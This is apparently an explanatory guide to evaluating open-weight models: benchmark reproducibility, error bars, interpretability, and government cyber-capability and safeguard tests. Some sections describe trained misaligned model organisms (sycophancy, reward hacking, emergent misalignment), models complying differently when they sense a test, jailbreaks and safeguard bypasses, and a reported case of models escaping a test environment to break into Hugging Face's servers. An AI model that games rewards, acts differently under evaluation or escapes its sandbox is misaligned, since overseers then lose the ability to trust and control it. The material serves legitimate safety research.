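Some models also have a setting for reasoning effort. Qwen3.8-27B has three levels and uses the highest by default. The effect varies between models. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which tests closed models on easy questions, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 94.9% at low effort and 97.8% at the highest. The share of questions it got right in all four attempts rose from 90.7% to 97.5%, so the extra effort mostly made it more consistent. Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same at both levels.

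### Quantization

Quantization often has a smaller effect than a mistake in the prompt or scoring. Verma compared Qwen3-14B with a 4-bit copy, which scored 0.7 points lower on MMLU, 0.6 points higher on GSM8K and 3.0 points lower on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. The drop on HumanEval is five tasks, which could easily be chance. A 4-bit Mistral model scored higher than the original on all three tests, which Verma also attributed to noise.

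So a well-made 4-bit copy is reasonable for early experiments, or when the original doesn't fit in memory. These results provide little evidence about refusals, long reasoning or rare behavior, so the paper should present its findings as results for the compressed copy. If possible, the team should also run a sample of the questions on the original.

The quality of a copy depends on who made it and how, and its model card may not show how good it is. FriendliAI's cards for two compressed versions of Qwen3.8-27B both reproduce the original model card. In one, FriendliAI warns that Qwen measured the quoted scores on the original weights. In the other, it states that nobody has compared the copy with the original on a benchmark. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) studies quantized models in public registries that do not work at all. It also cites research showing that an attacker can prepare a model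 so that it behaves badly only after someone quantizes it.

### Why identical settings can give different text

Even at temperature 0, the same model and prompt can produce different answers, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each addition rounds back down to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs add millions of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they are handling at once. The differences are tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes after that can be different.

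Other users' requests can change a model's answer. A provider groups requests into batches to save time, and the size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. After it rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 answers were identical, although the model ran more slowly. vLLM and SGLang have since added similar modes.

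Later work found the same problem in other parts of the engine. Verma switched Qwen3-8B between two programs that perform the same calculation, FlashAttention and FlashInfer, and the text changed for 55% of prompts. Repeated runs with the same program differed less than 1% of the time. But the model's scores with the two programs, 90.2% and 92.6%, differed by only six questions out of 256. Pape and colleagues found that turning off an option that reuses earlier calculations changed one model's GPQA score by 3.5 points, or seven questions.

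In Pape and colleagues' tests, no single numerical shortcut consistently raised or lowered scores. Most evaluators can therefore treat the resulting differences in score as noise, repeat the test a few times and report the spread. Reproducing the exact text matters more when a finding depends on one response, such as a single example of a model trying to deceive its user. Another team may never get the same text, so the researchers need to save the response and the full prompt.

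### How large the error bar should be

A benchmark has a limited number of questions, and a model might have done better or worse on a different set of similar questions. The usual 95% margin for a score p on n questions is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a score of 70% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 198) = 0.064, or 6.4 percentage points. The model's true accuracy on questions of this kind could plausibly be from about 64% to 76%. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions. Averaging repeated runs on the same 198 questions reduces the noise from sampling the model's answers, but it can't correct for an unusually easy or difficult set of questions.

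Two models can be compared more precisely when they answer the same questions. Suppose model A is right and model B wrong on 20 questions, the reverse is true on 10, and they agree on the rest. A leads by 5.1 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would give a margin of error of about 9 points for the difference. Using only the questions on which the models disagree reduces the margin to about 5.4 points, so A's lead falls just short of statistical significance. This calculation requires both models' results on every question, which is one reason to publish per-question results.

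The error bar covers only chance variation. A broken template or a bad extraction rule can move a score by 30 points, and the error bar won't show it because the same error recurs on every run.

### Settings to report

Pape and colleagues looked at 2,257 conference papers whose authors ran open models themselves but released no code. Only 36% named the engine. A paper that reports a score should include the settings below or point to a file that lists them.

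| | Own or rented machine | Inference provider |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Repository, commit hash and precision | Provider, exact model name, dates, and precision if known |
| Software | Engine and version, GPU type, batch size, caching | Router, if any, and whether it could switch providers |
| Prompt | Chat template, system prompt, worked examples in order | The same, plus the token count the provider reports |
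| Generation | Temperature and other sampling settings, reasoning effort, token limit, share of answers cut off | The same |
| Scoring | Harness and version, rule for finding answers, any model used as a judge | The same |
| Result | Number of questions and runs, error bar | The same, plus a repeat on another day |

The complete set of prompts and responses is the most useful record to keep. If someone finds a scoring mistake a year later, the team can rescore the old responses without rerunning the model. Safety researchers may have to withhold some of this material from the public version, such as a response containing working instructions for an attack, but they can still share the scores for each question.

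## Research that needs the weights and not just an API

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) examines what researchers do with downloaded weights that they could not do through an API. The study, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers several hundred papers.

They chose eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, mostly by popularity and test scores. For each family, they took up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named it in the title or abstract. They then set aside papers that only mentioned the model or only sent it prompts. Of 557 papers, 258 needed the weights (242 without duplicates). For comparison, they also collected 137 papers that used the closed models GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3. They sorted everything into eight kinds of use:

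| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Possible through an API? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | In part |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% | In part |
| Compression | 27% | No |
| Other changes, such as editing one layer | 16% | No |
| Continued pretraining on large amounts of text | 8% | No |
| Combining models | 8% | No |
| Measuring performance on different hardware | 1% | No |
| Prompting | Not counted | Yes |

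"In part" mostly refers to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. As of June 2025, customers could upload 512 megabytes of data, choose one of three training methods, adjust three settings and watch a few measures of progress. They could not write their own training method or see what changed inside the model. OpenAI had also halved the upload limit during the study, which could have disrupted any project that relied on the old limit.

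Some good research still fits within those limits. With only 3,600 examples, one team used the service to show that a model trained on "A is B" statements often fails to learn that B is A. But such papers are rare. None of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 papers in the sample fine-tuned those models, so Miller and colleagues had to search separately for the eight that fine-tuned GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

The study left out papers that only prompted open models, so 67% is not the share of all open-model research that involves fine-tuning. The sample ends in 2024 and includes no model with open training data, such as OLMo. The study groups papers by technique, not purpose, so it gives no figure for safety research. It also doesn't show how many of these researchers would have found another way to answer their question with only an API.

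### Reading a model's activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each list has 2,304 numbers. An API returns the generated text and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens, but not these lists.

The numbers are hard to interpret one at a time, because many of them seem to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that rewrites the activations in a more readable form. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the first step as:

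c = ReLU(Mx + b)

Here x is the list of activations, M and b are numbers that the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The new list, c, is much longer than x, but nearly all of its entries are zero for any given token. The SAE then computes an approximation of x from c, and it is trained to make this approximation accurate while using few nonzero entries. Ideally, each entry, or feature, stands for one recognisable thing, such as legal language or a person's name. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

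Training SAEs for a whole model costs more than most outside groups can afford, so Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) published a ready-made set, *Gemma Scope*, on the Hub. It covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and some layers of the 27B model. Google later released Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

In the 2024 paper *Do I Know This Entity?*, Javier Ferrando and colleagues used Gemma Scope to study why a model invents facts about some names and admits ignorance about others. The experiment had three steps:

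1. They collected the names of athletes, films, cities and songs, and tested what Gemma 2 knew about each one. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.
2. They ran the names through the SAEs and looked for features that were active mainly for known names, or mainly for unknown ones, in all four categories. They found both kinds.
3. They increased these features artificially while the instruction-tuned model answered questions. With the "unknown" feature turned up, the model declined to answer questions about names it knew. With the "known" feature turned up, it invented facts about names it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

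The third step matters most because a feature can be active during a behavior without causing it. The SAEs were trained on the base model, yet their features controlled refusals in the instruction-tuned one, so fine-tuning probably used a mechanism the base model already had. Through an API, the team could have counted the invented answers but could not have found or changed the features behind them.

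SAEs only approximate the model, and their features don't come with labels. A feature that seems to mean "unknown name" in four categories might respond to something else in a fifth.

### Training a model to have a known flaw

Researchers sometimes give a model a flaw on purpose to study it, much as biologists breed mice with a particular disease. They call the result a model organism. Since they know what is wrong with it, they can check whether a method for finding or fixing flaws works.

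Training a model to misbehave can take very little data. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used small adapters to produce several kinds of misbehavior. About 20 examples were enough to make a model sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear. The training set for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly, had about 1,000 examples.

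The best-known flaw of this kind is emergent misalignment. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an insecure answer. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect appeared in the closed GPT-4o and the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training data unrelated to code can also cause it. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) produced it in Qwen2.5-32B with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes in art.

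*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) shows what researchers can do with a model's weights. It first fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered the model's score on MASK, an honesty test, from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The second step used the original model. The researchers had already found a direction in its activations that corresponded to honesty. They pushed the flawed model's activations in that direction while it wrote, which is called steering, and tried two versions of the method:

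| | Misaligned answers | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 56.3% |
| After fine-tuning | 40.7% | 46.2% |
| With steering, first version | 24.2% | 79.4% |
| With steering, second version | 20.8% | 74.6% |

The direction from the original model still worked, so the fine-tuning had apparently not changed how the model represents honesty. Steering made the model more honest than it had been before but removed only 40 to 50% of the misaligned answers, presumably because a model can give terrible financial advice without being dishonest.

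A team could have done the first step through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, as Betley's team did with GPT-4o. The second step requires taking activations from one version of a model and changing them in another, which the service does not allow. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also needed the model from before the harmful fine-tuning. They found that its activations on the test questions could predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answers would be.

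The flaw in a model organism is artificial, so a method that removes a habit learned from 1,000 examples in an afternoon might fail on one that developed over months of ordinary training. Model organisms provide better evidence when a method fails, because a tool that can't find a flaw researchers planted is unlikely to find a subtler one.

### Changing whether a model thinks it is being tested

Models that reason before answering sometimes write that a request looks like a test. If they also behave differently when a request looks like a test, safety tests may give the wrong impression of how they behave in normal use. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) tried to measure this effect by directly changing three open models with 32 billion parameters: QwQ, Qwen3 and DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5.

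1. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. The two requests in a pair were nearly identical, but one mentioned a plausible website or organisation and the other an obviously fake one.
2. They had another language model read the reasoning and mark passages where the model wondered whether the user was testing it. It also marked passages where the model simply got on with the task.
3. They averaged the activations over each passage and trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to tell the two kinds apart. On new prompts, the probe was right 93% to 95% of the time.
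4. They looked for the 800 rows of weights closest to the direction the probe had learned, and changed each one:

new row = old row + α × m

In this formula, m is the probe's direction for test awareness. A positive α increases the model's test awareness and a negative α reduces it. QwQ mentioned being evaluated in 17.7% of its responses to the paired requests without the edit, 57.9% with a positive α and 0.8% with a negative one.

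Abdelnabi and Salem then gave the models 150 pairs of requests to use a document tool for something harmful, such as forging a university transcript. Half the requests named a real institution and half an invented one, such as "Test University". These were the results for real institutions:

| Model | Original | Test awareness lowered | Test awareness raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 36.2% complied | 28.8% | 56.3% |
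| Qwen3 | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

Qwen3 complied twice as often when its reasoning focused less on tests, while QwQ and the distilled model complied more when their reasoning focused more on tests. An ordinary safety test might therefore make Qwen3 look safer than it is and the other two look more dangerous. All three original models also complied more often when the institution was invented; the figure for QwQ was 69.7%.

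With about 150 requests, the margin of error is around six percentage points for a rate of 20%, so the small changes in the table, such as Qwen3's rise from 20.1% to 22.2%, could be due to chance. The researchers created the transcript test only after finding no significant change in compliance on two other sets of prompts, including HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They suggest that the model they used as a judge missed partial refusals. That may be right, but the main result still rests on one narrow kind of task.

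An edit meant to stop a model from thinking about tests might also weaken its refusals directly. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) found neurons that handle both test awareness and refusal. Making random changes of the same size is a useful check. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) did this with a 32-billion-parameter model, and the random changes did not reproduce the effects of steering. This rules out general damage to the model, but not an overlap with refusal.

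Researchers with only API access can use a rough substitute, telling the model in the prompt whether it is being tested. This can work surprisingly well. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trained a model to write a special marker whenever it detected a test. Saying in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, and prompts worked better than changing the activations. But an ordinary closed model isn't trained to report when it detects a test, so a researcher can't easily tell whether the prompt stopped it from detecting one.

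### Do auditors need the weights?

The same techniques matter for audits, in which outsiders check a company's model for risks. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) describe three main kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the ability to fine-tune. "Outside-the-box" access means information about how the company built and uses the model, such as its training data and internal test results.

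They argue against relying on black-box access for several reasons. Auditors can't try every possible prompt, so they have to guess where the failures are and can easily miss one that only an unusual input triggers. Auditors also can't study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. With white-box access, auditors can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to break the model's refusals, and use fine-tuning to bring out abilities the model doesn't normally show.

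*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more positive about black-box audits. It argues that these audits show how a system behaves in practice, work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. It treats black-box access as the minimum, though, and leaves open when auditors need more. A company's finished product needs testing with its filters on, which is a reason to do both black-box tests and tests with deeper access.

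A stronger reply is that a developer can give auditors deep access without publishing anything. In 2024, Casper and colleagues described an arrangement in which auditors can run any procedure on a model but cannot copy its weights. This would allow every white-box technique in their comparison.

In 2026, companies began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices, so far mainly to examine internal practices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, including Casper, 2026) describes the first two cases. In March, one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging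 Face's servers, but they could not query the model involved.

Larger agreements followed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in October. In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

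These assessors can study things that nobody can download. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in happened long before the final version of a model, so testing that version could not have caught it. The same limit applies to open-weight models. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 gets the finished weights but no record of what earlier versions did inside Moonshot.

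OpenAI and its critics disagree about how much the assessors can see. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the partners credible but thinks the program falls short of Altman's promise.

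Even when evaluators have good access, readers may not get to see the evidence. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. That concern is reasonable, and METR could disclose that there were redactions. But nobody outside can repeat the analysis, whereas anyone with four suitable GPUs can check Abdelnabi and Salem's results.

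So the reply refutes the claim that serious audits require published weights. For risks inside a company, embedded assessors are the better option and often the only one. But there are only a few of them, and they need the company's permission to work. With open weights, even a researcher no company would invite can test ideas the assessors haven't thought of.

### Do findings on small open models apply to frontier models?

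Most of the experiments above used models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, are usually much larger and trained more. A finding about a smaller model is useful for judging frontier models only if it also holds for them.

Emergent misalignment is a good example of a result that holds in both open models and GPT-4o, a leading model of its time. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with 6,000 questions in each. Every set made the model broadly misaligned, as similar data did with Qwen and Llama. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder to find features inside GPT-4o that controlled the effect. Only OpenAI could do that part, but its results fit well with what outsiders found by steering open models.

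Attacks carry over less reliably. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of small open models to calculate strings of text that made those models answer harmful requests, then tried the same strings on closed models. The attack worked about half the time on GPT-4 but only about 2% of the time on Claude 2, so testing only one of them would have been misleading about the other.

Results on test awareness are harder to generalize. The finding that steering can change safety-related behavior seems to hold more widely, since Anthropic reported a similar effect in 2025, but the size and direction of the effect vary between models. Abdelnabi and Salem's three models all came from the Qwen family and were the same size, yet lowering test awareness doubled compliance in one and slightly reduced it in the others. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026)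 found that smaller models respond more to a prompt's format and larger ones more to its context. Replacing a fake-looking web address might therefore keep a small model from detecting a test, but not a large one.

Evidence also tends to be weaker for larger models. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* trained its models of 7 to 20 billion parameters with five random seeds each, but the 70-billion-parameter versions with only one, because of the cost. A difference between the small and large models in such a study could be due to size or to an unusual training run.

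Researchers can do a few things about this without a developer's help. They can repeat the experiment on several sizes of model from one family to see whether the effect grows, shrinks or disappears. If they can get time on a large server, they can try one of the biggest open models. They can also turn the finding into a prediction about outputs and test it through an API, for instance by checking whether a closed model is more willing to forge a transcript for Test University than for Stanford. Only the developer, or an assessor with access to the model's activations, could find out whether any such difference has the same internal cause as in QwQ.

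## Testing a new release for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards

When a powerful open-weight model comes out, evaluators test its dangerous capabilities and its safeguards separately. A capability test measures which harmful tasks the model can do when it attempts them, such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack (an exploit). A safeguard test measures how often the model refuses harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak. Evaluators try to keep refusals out of capability tests because they make the model look less capable than it is.

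The most detailed published tests of open-weight models come from two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which now calls it CAISSI. Much of the two bodies' work concerns hacking, which is convenient to test because a program can check whether an attack worked. Checking a model's advice about a biological weapon would be much harder and more dangerous.

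### Choosing the tests

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is a useful example for anyone planning an evaluation. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment about three weeks later. Besides general tests of maths, science and programming, it included these:

| Question | Test | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model write exploits? | ExploitBench | 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser |
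| Can it solve hacking puzzles? | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 285 puzzles |
| Does it refuse openly malicious hacking questions? | A private set | 30 questions, asked plainly and with the best of 30 public jailbreaks |
| Does it refuse to build an exploit step by step? | Part of ExploitBench | 10 tasks of up to 300 messages |
| Can text hidden in an email or document take control of it? | HijackEval, also private | 4 malicious tasks and 3 places to hide the text, with 31 public attacks |

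GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users. None of the public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 malicious questions, even with a jailbreak, but never refused any of the ten exploit tasks. The questions stated a harmful purpose, while the tasks looked like ordinary security work. A team that used only the questions would have thought the model's safeguards against hacking were fairly good.

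CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. The test measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The result is therefore evidence of weaker refusals, but not strong evidence of how much the model would help someone.

### Testing through an API or on one's own copy

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. It used the 8-bit version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users. It checked its set-up for mistakes by reproducing the scores Z.ai had published for two benchmarks. It also used a prompt Z.ai recommends for maths questions, because scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

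A team that wants to measure the risk of misuse should usually test its own copy of the model. An attacker can also run their own copy, and no host can add filters or change the model during the test. The developer also can't read the test questions in its logs and train the next model on them. An API is better for studying the product that most people use, and it may be the only way to test a model before its weights are released. CAISI warns that its results, especially on safeguards, might have differed had it used Z.ai's API or another host.

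Agarwal (2026), of Anzen Research, tested Kimi K3 through two services. The developer's own service had reasoning turned on and a filter active, while another company's service ran the official weights with reasoning off and no filter. The results differed so much that Agarwal considers single scores too unstable for policy decisions. But because both reasoning and filtering changed, the comparison can't show how much the filter contributed. Changing one setting at a time would have been more informative.

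Evaluators also have to decide how to run the comparison models. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with the companies' filters turned off. For the safeguard tests, it left those filters on and ran GLM-5.2 without filters, as someone hosting it would get it. This is sensible, but most outside groups can't obtain the unfiltered versions, so closed models may refuse some tasks in those groups' tests and look weaker than they are.

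### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were public

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. A joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), came out on 23 July. Because of how the model was hosted, the two institutes could run only a small selection of hacking tests.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable American models achieved it in 20 tasks on average. (Zero out of 41 does not rule out the ability. A model that succeeded 7% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 41.)

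The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either test.

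GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score was 24% here but 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment, completed only two weeks earlier. The difference is larger than the earlier score's margin of 0.9 points, so it's safer to compare models within one evaluation than across two.

Moonshot then published the weights as promised, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Early testing is valuable because nobody can recall released weights, and even a few days' warning gives defenders some time. But testing a hosted model can't confirm that the files published later contain the same model, so a team that tests early should repeat a few tests on the downloaded weights.

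Developers can make early testing easier by delaying the release of a model's weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it.

### Measuring how far an open model is behind

Evaluators often describe an open model's ability as a lag, meaning how many months earlier a closed model reached the same level.

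In September 2025, CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models. It tested R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 on ability, cost, security and political censorship. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American comparison models.

That December, CAISI compared the same DeepSeek models with Kimi K2 Thinking. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, R1 scored 16.7%, V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking both scored 40.0%, and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in hacking and maths. The Cybench scores support that, but on CVE-Bench, another hacking test, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%. Kimi K2 Thinking also beat GPT-5 on one maths test, by 93.1% to 91.8%.

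When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro the following April, it combined the results into a single number using item response theory, a method from school testing. The method assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with this probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Software then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus has about three times the odds of solving any given task. If Opus solves a task half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should solve it about 24% of the time.

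V4 Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months. DeepSeek's own results suggested only two. Much of the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (maths) | 97% | 92% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 74% | 79% |
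| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (programming, private) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 63% |

CAISI gives equal weight to five subjects, but in this evaluation it tested two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, with only one benchmark each. DeepSeek's model did badly on both, and its hacking score was an estimate from only part of the benchmark. With a different mix of tests, the estimated lag could easily have been a few months shorter or longer.

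Two months after V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. This lag of only six months contrasts with CAISI's claim, reported in The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, that Chinese models were losing ground.

### The gap in hacking ability

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) looked only at hacking. In July it estimated that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

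UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and ten attempts at The Last Ones. Its results for GLM-5.2 fit well with CAISI's:

| Open model | Evaluator and tests | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
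| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

The estimate of 4 to 7 months leaves out DeepSeek V4 Pro's poor result on The Last Ones, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months earlier and was not the best closed model for hacking even then, so DeepSeek's lag on that test was more than seven months. UK AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has fewer networks. But only eight of the 70 short tasks were at expert level, so they provide limited evidence about the hardest work.

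UK AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. The limit of 100 million tokens per network attempt might add to the underestimate for a model that reasons at great length.

Attackers may also care about price. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on a network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one attempt with Opus cost as much as about 70 with DeepSeek's model.

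### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removed training data

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, in October 2026. It was available through Moonshot's API immediately, and the company promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November.

According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot tried to make the model less useful to attackers by removing hacking data before it released the weights. This lowered the model's score on one test of hacking ability from 90.5% to 81%. The original Kimi K3 had scored 33%, so the new model kept about five-sixths of the improvement. These are Moonshot's own figures, and no outsider can repeat the comparison without the version that scored 90.5%.

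In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Kimi with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new simulated networks. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the set-up. Both models had the same hacking tools and no internet connection. UK AISI turned off Mythos 5's safeguards but used Kimi as released, through an API. The first network, Doing Life, represents a small company with basic protections, such as antivirus software on every machine.

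Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, gives the results:

| Network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 attempts |
| A harder version of Doing Life | 1 success | No success |
| Zero Energy, the hardest | No success | No success |

Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42. Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks, and UK AISI did not have to jailbreak or modify it.

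Mythos 5 was four months older than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the result fits UK AISI's earlier estimate of the gap. Closed models have kept improving. A week earlier, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027.

It would be wrong to conclude that removing the data had no effect. Without the removal, Kimi might have done better on these networks. The tests do show that the model was still as successful as a leading closed model from June. That isn't very surprising, because breaking into a network also takes programming, planning and knowledge of how computers are set up, and a model can learn all of these from harmless text. (Whether the removal would survive further training by someone else is a separate question.)

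Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals follow the same pattern as GLM-5.2's. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model helped with only 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, but with nearly all of them in the most successful tests of a simple bypass. UK AISI needed no bypass, presumably because its tasks did not look openly malicious.

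### What ten attempts can show

Kimi K3.1 Pro completed Doing Life three times and Mythos 5 completed it twice. That is the closest possible split of five successes, so it is no evidence that Kimi is better.

This result is also weak evidence that the models are equally good. With three successes in ten attempts, Kimi's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, and Mythos 5's could be anywhere from 3% to 56%, so either model could succeed several times as often as the other. These are exact 95% confidence intervals, because the usual approximation is unreliable with so few attempts.

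If the true rates were 30% and 20%, an evaluator would need about 290 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $42 an attempt, Kimi's share would cost about $12,000 if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones. A government institute could afford this, though UK AISI has not given the cost for Mythos 5.

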